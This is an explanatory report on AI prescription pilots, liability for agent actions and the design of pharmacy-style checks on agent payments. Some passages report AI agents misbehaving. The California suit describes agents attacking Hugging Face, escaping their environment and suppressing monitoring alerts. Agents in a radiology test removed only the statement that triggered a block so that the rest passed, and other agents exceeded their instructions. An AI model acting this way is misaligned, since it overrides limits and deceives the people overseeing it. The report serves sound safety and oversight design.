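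Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and according to Nau it has acknowledged that the company and its doctors are liable for errors. But its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting AI renewals from the cap, and its slides list changes to the terms to clarify liability. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided how far such a company is responsible.

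The pharmacist's position is also uncertain. Utah's learned intermediary rule assumes that a doctor has weighed the drug's general risks for the patient. In the pilot's later phases, a doctor may have last weighed them a year before the AI renews the prescription. The law firm Quarles, in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, asks how a pharmacist's corresponding responsibility applies when an AI makes the decision. That federal duty concerns controlled drugs, which the pilot excludes, so the question does not yet arise.

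### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since added a pilot in which another company, Legion Health, renews mental-health drugs. In October 2026 it also let Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that this pilot lasts one year and covers acne treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it has three stages of review by doctors. An AI that starts a treatment has to make the diagnosis, while one that renews a drug can rely on a clinician's earlier diagnosis. Acne is a sensible place to begin because a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner. The state had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when it prepared its slides.

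State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA's restraint, which a later administration could end.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the House of Representatives, would give AI prescribing a firmer basis by letting an AI system count as a prescriber under federal law if the state had authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill had not become law by the time of the Associated Press report, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. The federal health department has taken a smaller step by asking for advice on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, with comments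 due in February 2026, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

### Models that look for pharmacy errors

Pharmacies have also used language models. A pharmacy has to turn a doctor's shorthand into directions a patient can follow, and a mistake can change the dose. An early study, *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues at Amazon, 2024), describes a system that used a model to pick out details such as the dose and frequency, then assembled the directions with fixed rules. In live use at Amazon Pharmacy, it cut near misses (errors that staff caught before they reached a patient) by 33%. The system made the label match the prescription but did not check whether the drug suited the patient.

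Ong, Jin and colleagues tested that harder task in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties*, published in Cell Reports Medicine in 2025. They planted 91 errors in 40 invented patient cases and compared a model alone, a pharmacist alone and a pharmacist using the model. The pharmacist using the model did best, finding 61% of the errors. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacist using the model was about one and a half times as accurate as the pharmacist alone.

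This is good evidence that a model can help a pharmacist, but the two together still missed about four in ten errors. About 57% of the problems they flagged were real. That share would be much lower for ordinary prescriptions because errors are rarer in them. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so current ones would probably do better.

### When a model both writes and checks

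Doctronic's agreement provides for a language model to review every patient conversation for quality and safety. The reviewing model isn't subject to fatigue, and it can catch a skipped question or advice that contradicts a guideline. But a model of the same kind as the first may make the same mistakes, and a reviewer that reads only the conversation can't find facts missing from it, such as kidney disease the patient never mentioned.

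A pharmacist may have information that the prescribing AI lacks. The pharmacy has its own dispensing record, and Nau points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's AI cannot. A second model could be a better checker if it had laboratory results or medical records that the first model did not have.

A pharmacist should therefore screen an AI's renewal for the same problems as a doctor's, but pay more attention to what the patient may have left out. The pharmacist might ask the patient when she last saw a doctor, whether anything has changed since, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. A phone call may also achieve less than it would with an ordinary prescription. The agreement lets pharmacists take questions to a Doctronic doctor, but that doctor may never have met the patient.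 Her usual doctor is more likely to know why she takes the drug and whether someone is monitoring her.

The agreement also requires a label telling the pharmacist that an AI issued the renewal. If every renewal carries the same label, pharmacists will probably stop noticing it. A short summary of the patient's answers, with the date of her last blood test, would give them something to check.

Pharmacists' doubts about AI renewals are also worth collecting in one place, because a single pharmacist might see only one or two of the cases caused by a fault in Doctronic's system. Unlike one doctor's bad habit, such a fault could affect everyone who uses the system. The agreement has Doctronic track, from the second phase onward, how often pharmacists refer renewals to its doctors. Breaking that figure down by drug would make a recurring fault much easier to spot.

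## Who is legally responsible for a permitted but unsuitable agent action

Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves patients free to sue. Most companies that run agents have no agreement with a regulator, so if a permitted action causes a loss, ordinary negligence, contract and product liability law determines who pays. Courts have barely begun to apply that law to agents. In August 2026 a federal appeals court said there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what agents do.

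### Courts treat an agent as a tool

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sought to keep out the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shops on Amazon for its users. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit lifted a lower court's order under the federal anti-hacking law. The judges reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, gained access to Amazon's computers. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including torts, a category of civil wrongs that includes negligence.

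Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, notes that this could lead Amazon to sue users instead. He also expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users, with no clear line for when the provider becomes responsible. The law firm WSGR advises providers not to connect their own computers directly to the sites their agents use. That advice could discourage safety checks, because a vendor that reviews every action on its own servers is more involved than one that only supplies software. But the ruling concerns access under the anti-hacking laws, and courts may never extend it to safety checks.

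The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

The law changes less than it seems to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won by blaming an AI's autonomy, which is the argument the law forbids. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. A company can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, which comes close to the forbidden argument. Foreseeability is getting harder to dispute because researchers have published how often agents exceed their instructions.

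The committee's example of a company blaming its software was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

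The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the case doesn't settle whether a disclaimer would have worked. Legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked, and it seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer. A court dealing with a larger loss would probably want to know how the company had tested the chatbot.

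### Negligence by the deployer

The deployer is the company that sets up the agent, gives it credentials and decides which checks to run. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property, and a court could apply that rule to a deployer's agent. A deployer might fail to use ordinary care by leaving a powerful credential where the agent can read it, as happened at PocketOS, or by switching off the permission checks.

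Getting compensation may be harder than proving carelessness. When agents cause harm, they mostly destroy data or spend money, and American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. A car-rental company that lost its bookings in the PocketOS deletion would probably have to rely on its contract with PocketOS, and that contract might cap the damages.

Vendors can protect themselves the same way. Doctronic's terms included such a cap, and a vendor can warn customers, as Anthropic did, that its checker may miss dangerous actions. Such terms may work against a customer who accepted them, but they don't bind outsiders. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger has agreed to nothing and may not know that an agent was involved.

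### An agent that orders forty melons

If a shopper asks an agent for four melons and it orders forty, the shopper has probably bought all forty. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, and an order from a person's software counts as that person's own act. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

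Under the Act, if a shopper mistypes the quantity on a grocer's automated site, and the site gives no chance to correct it, the shopper can cancel the order, provided they promptly report the error, return the goods and have not benefited from them. The drafters' comments confirm that this rule applies only to mistakes by people. If the shopper's own agent makes the mistake, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the shopper would usually have to show that the grocer had reason to know of the error or that enforcing the sale would be grossly unfair. An order for forty melons at the normal price might not give the grocer reason to suspect a mistake.

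Under another of the Act's rules, if both sides have agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one uses it, that side can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by using it. Two companies whose agents trade with each other could benefit from this rule by agreeing on a soundness check, but ordinary shoppers rarely have such an agreement.

Banks may struggle to settle disputes over what an agent bought. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) says that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. If a shopper asks for four melons and the agent buys forty, the payment record shows forty, and the request for four may exist only in the agent's log.

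### The European product rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products first marketed from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

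One provision fits checkers closely. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. They must also consider all other circumstances, so one missed deletion wouldn't automatically make a checker defective. The later release of a better checker wouldn't automatically make it defective either.

Under the directive, no contract term can reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The manufacturer also can't pay less because a third party contributed to the harm, although it may pay less if the injured person was at fault. If a user carelessly approves a command that deletes a housemate's photographs, the housemate could still claim the full loss from the maker of a defective agent. In Utah, by contrast, each defendant in a negligence case pays only its own share of the damages.

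But only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used professionally. It would not have helped PocketOS, and it doesn't cover an unwanted purchase, where the shopper loses only money. It therefore excludes most of the losses that coding agents cause at work.

### Who could owe a checker's duty

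A pharmacist's duty is to the patient, who is usually not the person who wrote the prescription. An agent's action can also harm someone other than the user who requested it, for example by destroying a colleague's work or cancelling a stranger's booking. But a prescription names the patient, whereas it may be unclear whose files a command will delete until it has run.

Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the user and the deployer through the main agent and its subagents to the tools they call. The agents can't be legally responsible because they can't owe a legal duty. The list also omits the model developer, which grants no authority over the customer's systems but often supplies the checker. The candidates are therefore the user, the deployer, the tool provider and the model developer.

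| Party | What it controls | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and often the checker | Typical error rates, but little about one customer's systems |
| Tool provider, such as a cloud host | Whether a command takes effect and can be undone | The state of the data, but not the user's request |
| Deployer | Credentials, settings and backups | Which systems are live and who depends on them |
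| User | The request and any approval | What the request meant |

No court has yet applied the pharmacist's rules to these parties, so what follows is an argument by analogy.

A pharmacist doesn't have to warn patients of a drug's general risks, because the doctor has weighed them. Similarly, a checker shouldn't have to warn before every deletion that deletions can go wrong. Such warnings would only train people to ignore the checker.

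The drug rule works because the manufacturer must tell doctors about the risks. The model developer would owe an equivalent duty to the deployer, or directly to a consumer who uses the agent without an expert in between. The disclosure should include the checker's measured miss rate and the conditions under which it rises. Saying that the checker "may miss" some actions is too vague if the developer knows it misses about one in six.

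The excuse is also weaker for agents because the user often hasn't chosen the command the way a doctor chooses a drug. A deployer that understands the general risks of coding agents still hasn't considered whether a particular database should be deleted at that moment.

A pharmacy that knows of a patient's allergy must warn the patient or her doctor. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it. If Claude Code found unsaved work and ran the command anyway, its developer would be in much the same position as that pharmacy. The developer could reasonably owe a duty to the user and to anyone else whose work the check had identified.

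A deployer would owe a similar duty if its records showed that a database was live, and a user would owe one if a colleague had said to leave certain files alone. A cloud host would know that a volume held data but usually wouldn't know that deleting it was a mistake, so its duty might be only to ask for confirmation.

This rule gives developers a reason to provide their checkers with less information. Anthropic withholds tool results for security, but a developer whose checker has no information about who owns a file is also less liable if the agent deletes it. The Illinois court responded to the same concern about pharmacies by saying that customers rely on them. People who turn on an automatic check also rely on it, especially if the vendor has advertised it as a replacement for their own approval.

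Pharmacists are responsible for catching obvious errors in a prescription, such as a lethal dose, and failing to notice one is no excuse. For an agent, an obvious error would be one that a competent checker could recognize from the request and the command alone. For example, a user asks an agent to delete duplicates, and the agent proposes to delete everything. The company that runs the checker would owe a duty to catch such errors, both to the user and to anyone else who would foreseeably lose data.

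A rule limited to plain errors would cover only some bad actions. Most of the out-of-scope actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues broke only unstated rules, so the errors weren't plain. The better claim might be against a user who left the rules out or a deployer who never recorded them. A court would be much less sympathetic when a checker approves an action it has rated as poorly authorized, as Codex's checker sometimes did.

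A pharmacist who owes a duty is liable only for falling below the standard of care and causing the harm. No accepted standard exists yet for checkers. Most would easily meet one based on human performance, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, but many might fail one based on the best available checker.

Causation would often be the main dispute. A vendor could argue that the user would have approved the command despite any warning, and most of Anthropic's testers did approve a dangerous command. But those testers saw an ordinary prompt. A message that the command would delete a live database and its backups might well have stopped Alexey Grigorev. As in the Jensen case, causation depends on the content of the warning and who would have read it.

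### Does a logged warning count as knowledge?

Legal responsibility probably depends on whether a person saw the warning. A user who reads that a command will delete live data and clicks "allow" is in much the same position as the Walgreens pharmacist who overrode an alert. But auto mode usually returns a block to the agent, which tries something else, and the warning may go into a log that nobody reads.

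Under a test of actual knowledge, an unread log would prove little, though a deployer that deliberately avoided its logs because it suspected what they contained might be wilfully blind. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have read the logs, which seems right for repeated or serious warnings. One entry is weak evidence if most blocks are false alarms, but thirty entries about the same credential are much stronger evidence.

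No court has decided who is legally responsible when an AI agent takes a permitted but unsuitable action. The closest case began on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days in July, during OpenAI's own testing. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly, and acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly.

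Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The case is an imperfect guide to responsibility for permitted actions because those agents broke out of their permitted environment, and the state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, not negligence. A ruling could still show how much weight a court gives to a company's own incident records.

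### Does liability lead firms to warn less?

The suit also shows that a firm might prefer to keep fewer records because they can be used against it. Boone reports that California's attorney general cited OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Walmart's refusal forms created the same risk for Walmart.

Liability can also give whoever issues warnings a reason to issue more, as it probably does for the companies that sell drug-interaction tables. Those who receive the warnings have a reason to want fewer. A developer that supplies both the agent and its checker has both reasons, so the effect of liability is hard to predict.

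Under the European directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, but its own ignorance is no defence. Once a claim is plausible, courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to, they must presume the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. This discourages manufacturers from hiding logs, but gives them less reason to keep logs in the first place, because the duty covers only evidence they have.

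Good records alone don't help an injured person much. A passenger whose booking has vanished, for example, also needs somewhere to complain. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear evidence of monitoring records in 37, but clear evidence of a way for people to challenge an action in only one. They chose the documents for their detail and could not see private arrangements, so the true figures may be higher.

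### Professional duty, product liability or insurance

Under a professional-style duty, courts would judge a checker's provider by what a competent provider would do with the same information. The duty could also protect people other than the user. This matters because, as Shi and DiFranzo report, Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected agents' loyalty and their relations with third parties. Karwaki's proposal for a legal relationship between pharmacist and patient could serve as a model. But companies that make checkers lack the licence, years of common training and settled list of things to check that pharmacists have. If courts based the standard on current industry practice, they might set it too low.

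Product liability avoids most arguments about who knew what. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, told the legislature that people injured by AI should have the same redress as people injured by any other product. Legal scholar Michael Duffy, whom the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, warns against treating AI as a legal person if that would let the companies that profit from it escape liability. Product liability suits a checker that fails in the same way for every customer much better than it suits a vague request, which perhaps only the user could have clarified.

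As the committee described it in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would have courts presume that a developer was not liable if an approved private body had already certified its model, though an injured person could rebut the presumption. This could encourage firms to test their checkers and share the results. It would also make the certifier's tests very important, and the same checker's miss rate has varied from under 10% to over 60% depending on how clearly the request stated its limits.

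If a policy covered harm regardless of fault, insurance could pay an injured outsider without a long dispute about which of four companies was careless. An insurer could also charge more for agents that run without a check. To set fair premiums, it would need to know how often permitted actions cause losses in ordinary use, and nobody has published a reliable figure.

For agents used at work, a duty of care on the deployer seems the best starting point, because the deployer chooses the credentials and backups and can find out which systems matter. The developer should be liable for defects in the checker and for misleading claims about what it catches. Some people would still go uncompensated, particularly if their loss is purely financial and the deployer was reasonably careful.

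## Designing an agent check on the pharmacy pattern

A company that lets an agent pay its bills usually has the records it needs to judge each payment. Suppose a furniture maker authorizes an agent to pay invoices of up to $50,000, and a timber supplier it has used for years sends one for $40,000. The payment is within the limit, but a soundness check must still determine whether the company should pay this invoice now.

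*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) outlines an invoice agent for small companies that does part of this. The agent compares each invoice with the supplier's record, the purchase order and the goods receipt (the warehouse's note of what arrived). It can't release large payments or change supplier records. The second restriction matters because an agent that could edit a supplier's bank details could make its own bad payment look correct.

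### Five tests for one invoice

Most of the pharmacist's checks have a counterpart in accounts payable. A duplicate drug corresponds to a duplicate payment, a wrong dose to an unusual amount, a drug interaction to a conflict with another payment in the queue, and a known allergy to a supplier on hold. Changed bank details are more like a forged prescription, because the doubt is whether the real supplier sent them, but the same check can cover them too.

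| Test | Record it needs | What to do if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | Ledger of past payments | Refuse if the company has already paid that invoice number; ask if only the amount and goods match |
| Unusual amount | Purchase order, price list, goods receipt | Ask about a small difference; hold for a large one |
| Conflict with pending payments | Payment queue, credit notes | Hold until someone decides which payment is right |
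| Supplier on hold | Current fraud and compliance status | Refuse until someone lifts the hold |
| Changed bank details | Log of changes to the supplier's record | Hold until someone phones the supplier on an older number |

The agent can pay an invoice that passes every test, unless the amount alone justifies a review. An "ask" sends a question to the requester, who can settle it alone. A hold needs a second person in the finance department to resolve it. A refusal blocks the payment, and only a change to the underlying record can lift it.

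The first two tests cover mistakes that agents do make. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for something it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Agents also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's list price. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine of its repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The best three models passed 79 of 80 payment tasks, so a company with a strong model may gain less from these tests. But looking up a ledger costs almost nothing, and people make the same mistakes. According to Food Logistics' *Duplicate Payments, Pricing Discrepancies and Payments of Cancelled Invoices Remain Top Causes*, duplicate payments account for 18% of the profit that companies lose through overpayment, and pricing discrepancies account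 for 13%.

Checking for an exact match on the invoice number will miss a copy that someone has renumbered. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that looks for approximate matches across several details. This catches more duplicates, but it also flags this month's rent because it looks like last month's. When the agent finds an approximate match, it should therefore ask about the payment rather than refuse it.

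The amount test needs a price list because an overcharge can look genuine. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) gives the example of a real supplier that delivered the service and uses the right account but charges 30% above its own listed price.

The check should read these records just before payment. In one test in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a correction to a goods receipt arrives while the agent is working, and an invoice that had matched no longer does. The accounting system also returns only "submitted" for the agent's first posting, so the agent has to look in the ledger to see what happened. An agent that doesn't look might pay again.

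Not every change matters. Muro points out that a supplier can move its headquarters and replace its chief executive without affecting an approved payment. The company also has to decide in advance what the agent should do if the fraud database is unavailable. The agent should wait before paying $40,000 for timber, but it could reasonably go ahead and pay $40 for stationery.

### When a review is worth its cost

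Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of having someone review it. Paying without a review costs *p* × *L* on average. If the reviewer always gets the answer right, a review costs *c*. The company should therefore hold the payment when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *L*.

With a $20 review and a $40,000 loss, the threshold is 20 ÷ 40,000, or 0.05%, so the company should hold any payment with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that only a threshold of this form minimizes the expected cost, provided the estimate of *p* is accurate.

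If 1 in 1,000 of the company's invoices is wrong, a typical invoice above $20,000 is worth reviewing even if no test has failed. The agent can skip the review for the timber invoice only if the tests show that the payment is safer than average. For a $400 invoice the threshold is 5%, so a review makes sense only if something looks wrong.

The agent's own confidence is a poor estimate of *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and found them overconfident in 66% of the comparisons. Newer models may do better, but probably no model can reliably tell a 0.03% chance of error from a 0.08% chance.

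The company can estimate *p* from its own history instead. If it audits 6,000 payments that passed all five tests and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.05%. A small firm may need years to collect that many, and until then it should review every invoice of this size, since a $20 review adds only 0.05% to the cost of the timber.

### Recoverable money and busy reviewers

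The simple rule assumes that the company never gets its money back, that the reviewer catches every error, and that waiting costs nothing. Let *r* be the share of the loss the company can recover, *q* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *d* the cost of the delay. The threshold becomes

*p* > (*c* + *d*) ÷ (*q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*).

The table applies this to the timber invoice, changing one assumption at a time.

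| Assumption | Calculation | Hold above |
|---|---|---|
| The simple rule | 20 ÷ 40,000 | 0.05% |
| The company can recover 58% of the money | 20 ÷ 16,800 | 0.12% |
| The company can recover 95% of the money | 20 ÷ 2,000 | 1% |
| The reviewer catches 13.6% of errors | 20 ÷ 5,440 | 0.37% |
| The delay forfeits a 2% discount | 820 ÷ 40,000 | 2.05% |

The 58% comes from fraud cases in 2025, when an FBI team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts, according to Security Point Break (2026). A company shouldn't count on that rate, because it covers only the 3,900 incidents the team handled, and frozen money still has to be returned. The FBI puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, which includes criminals posing as suppliers, at $3 billion. Some payments can't be reversed, including those studied in *Agentic Commerce Bench*.

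An honest supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, so 95% is a more reasonable assumption there. The same invoice therefore needs a stricter threshold for changed bank details than for a suspected duplicate.

Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer who misses that many is worth much less than the simple rule assumes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a different case, in which the reviewer takes over the decision and may get it wrong. The threshold then rises by the reviewer's error rate. If the reviewer would get 1% of payments wrong, the agent should hand over only payments with more than a 1.05% chance of error.

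A delay can cost the company the discount, and the doctors in the warfarin trial also found that delays from a hard stop can be harmful. The company can avoid most of this cost by running the tests when the invoice arrives, then repeating the ones that depend on facts that could change just before payment.

Even a good threshold can produce more work than the reviewers can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises companies to convert a check's error rates into an expected number of cases. Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive each day and five are wrong. A check that catches 90% of the wrong invoices and flags 5% of the correct ones will hold about 54 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes more than 13 hours.

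If the company's only reviewer has time for 30 cases, they should take those with the largest expected loss first. Each review then costs more than $20, because it takes the place of another review. If reviewing the most valuable case left out would have saved $100, the threshold for reviewing a $40,000 invoice rises to 0.25%.

Holding too many payments can also make the reviews worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 cases. When the reviewer had to see every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the software wrongly passed some itself. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and used only 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't predict results in a real office. But people do seem to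 review less reliably when they get too many approval prompts.

Standing approvals can shorten the queue. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each to a narrow pattern. The furniture maker could give standing approval for rent payments of one amount to one landlord at one account. An approval for "all payments to landlords" would remove the check from payments that need it.

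### What to tell the requester

A pharmacist's call to a doctor works best when it names the problem and the decision the doctor has to make. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that every flag name the person who decides, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, the recommended action, why the software can't decide, what is on hold and what will restart it. All of this fits in a short message:

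> The $40,000 payment to Alder Timber is on hold, and no money has left. The supplier's bank account changed on 3 June, and this invoice arrived on 5 June. Nobody has confirmed the change, and the software can't identify who made the request. Maria Ortiz in accounts should phone the supplier on the number in the 2024 contract, not the one on the invoice, then release or cancel the payment. The invoice is due on 30 June.

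A message containing only "high risk: approve?" would give Ortiz nothing she could check. If she doesn't reply in time, AWS advises passing the case to someone else or falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

The agent should get a reason too, but it shouldn't be able to clear every hold itself. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which six models wrote entries in simulated hospital records. The checks returned a reason for each block and let the agent revise. In 24% of the runs where a check correctly blocked something, a serious error remained at the end. Sometimes the agent had removed only the statement that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. An accounts agent can reasonably answer a hold by attaching a missing goods receipt, but only a person should clear a hold on a new bank account.

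### Work that has no dose range

Invoices are easy to check because bookkeeping already requires most of the records, and a price list works roughly like a dose range. A coding agent told to "tidy up this project" has no table of normal deletions to consult, and perhaps only a colleague knows the fact that decides whether a deletion is appropriate.

The radiology study shows how much harder checking is when it requires judging the content of documents. With permissions alone, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side. With 11 fixed rules added, the rate was 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a model as a second checker reduced it to 13.2%. About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but the agents completed as many tasks as before.

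Many of the remaining errors came from trusting a bad source. Some scenarios included a plausible but misleading document, such as a letter from another hospital naming the wrong side. The agents opened the document in 83% of those runs, and 58% of the serious false statements they wrote in those runs cited it. The rules could confirm that a source existed and was current, but not that it was correct.

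One reply is to build the missing records. Pharmacies didn't always have shared databases of controlled drugs either, and the US government's Do Not Pay system now centralizes data that agencies can use to prevent improper payments. But shared data hasn't ended the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* reports nearly $162 billion in such payments in fiscal year 2024.

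A check can also learn what is normal from experience. The system built by Cheng and colleagues, which revises its rules after each task, had unsafe outcomes in 14.0% of 1,024 tasks, compared with 28.1% for an agent with a fixed checker. But it received reliable feedback after every task, whereas a company may not learn for months that a deletion was a mistake. Learning from experience works for repetitive jobs and is much weaker for one-off requests, where the check will have to ask the user more often.

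### Who the checker works for

A pharmacist is licensed and owes a duty to the patient, but an agent's checker often comes from the company that makes the agent. That company wants the agent to finish tasks without annoying anyone. The company could make the checker more lenient, and its customers might never notice.

South Korea's experience suggests that such incentives matter. Doctors there used to sell the drugs they prescribed and keep the difference between what the insurer paid and what the drugs cost them. *Antimicrobial Resistance Determinants and Future Control* explains that doctors in many Asian countries made up for low fees by prescribing large amounts of antibiotics. In 2000, South Korea barred doctors from dispensing drugs, despite strong opposition from doctors and drug companies.

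*Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing* summarizes a study by Park, Soumerai, Adams and colleagues (2005) of 50,999 illnesses at 1,372 clinics. After the ban, the share of patients who received antibiotics fell from 80.8% to 72.8% for viral illnesses, but only from 91.6% to 89.7% for bacterial illnesses. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so doctors seem to have cut back mainly on prescriptions that were unlikely to help.

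The summary mentions no comparison group, so something else that changed in 2000 might explain part of the fall. Nearly three-quarters of patients with viral illnesses still got antibiotics. *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016) reports that the rate for colds and similar infections fell from 72.9% in 2002 to 42.7% in 2013, but by then the government had added prescription reviews and public reporting. Antibiotic resistance did not fall significantly.

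This is evidence about removing a profit motive more than about adding a second reviewer, because the doctors themselves began to prescribe differently. For agents, it supports taking control of the check away from anyone who gains when more actions go through. The furniture maker can buy a model from the agent's developer and still control the records, tests and threshold itself. It has a good reason to set the threshold sensibly because it bears the loss from a bad payment.

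Having the customer own the check doesn't protect outsiders, such as a supplier whose sound invoice it keeps rejecting. They would have to rely on their contracts and liability law. A licence isn't complete protection either, if the government was right that CVS's staffing and targets rushed its pharmacists. The company could test its checker the way the Chicago Tribune tested pharmacies, by planting bad invoices and counting how many get through. It should also plant some unusual but sound invoices to count false alarms.

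### Fast actions and harmless steps

An agent can take hundreds of actions while a pharmacist reads one prescription, and each may look harmless. If the agent splits the $120,000 owed to the timber supplier into three payments of $40,000, each payment is under the $50,000 limit. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that signed confirmations can't stop an agent from dividing a harmful goal into legitimate steps, and adds that human institutions have the same weakness.

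Pharmacies deal with part of this problem by watching refill dates. The invoice check can also add what the company is about to pay a supplier to what it has paid that supplier in the past 30 days, and compare the total with the purchase orders. This catches split payments and repeated small overcharges, but not a series of actions that causes a kind of harm nobody thought to track.

Most of an agent's steps don't need a check, so speed is less of a problem than it seems. In the radiology study, the serious errors all arose when the agents wrote an entry or reported the task as complete, not while they were reading records. An accounts agent can read a thousand invoices in a minute and still wait a day to pay one, since suppliers often allow weeks for payment. Where an agent must buy things within seconds for a fraction of a cent each, a $20 review makes no sense, and a cap on total spending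 is better protection.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

It is tempting to add a second checker and multiply the miss rates. If each misses 10% of bad payments, the two together should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But the general rule is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of *those* that the second also misses.

The second figure equals the second checker's usual miss rate only if the two checkers' misses are unrelated. If the second checker misses half of the bad payments that get past the first, 5% of all bad payments get through. If it misses all of them, 10% get through, the same as with the first checker alone.

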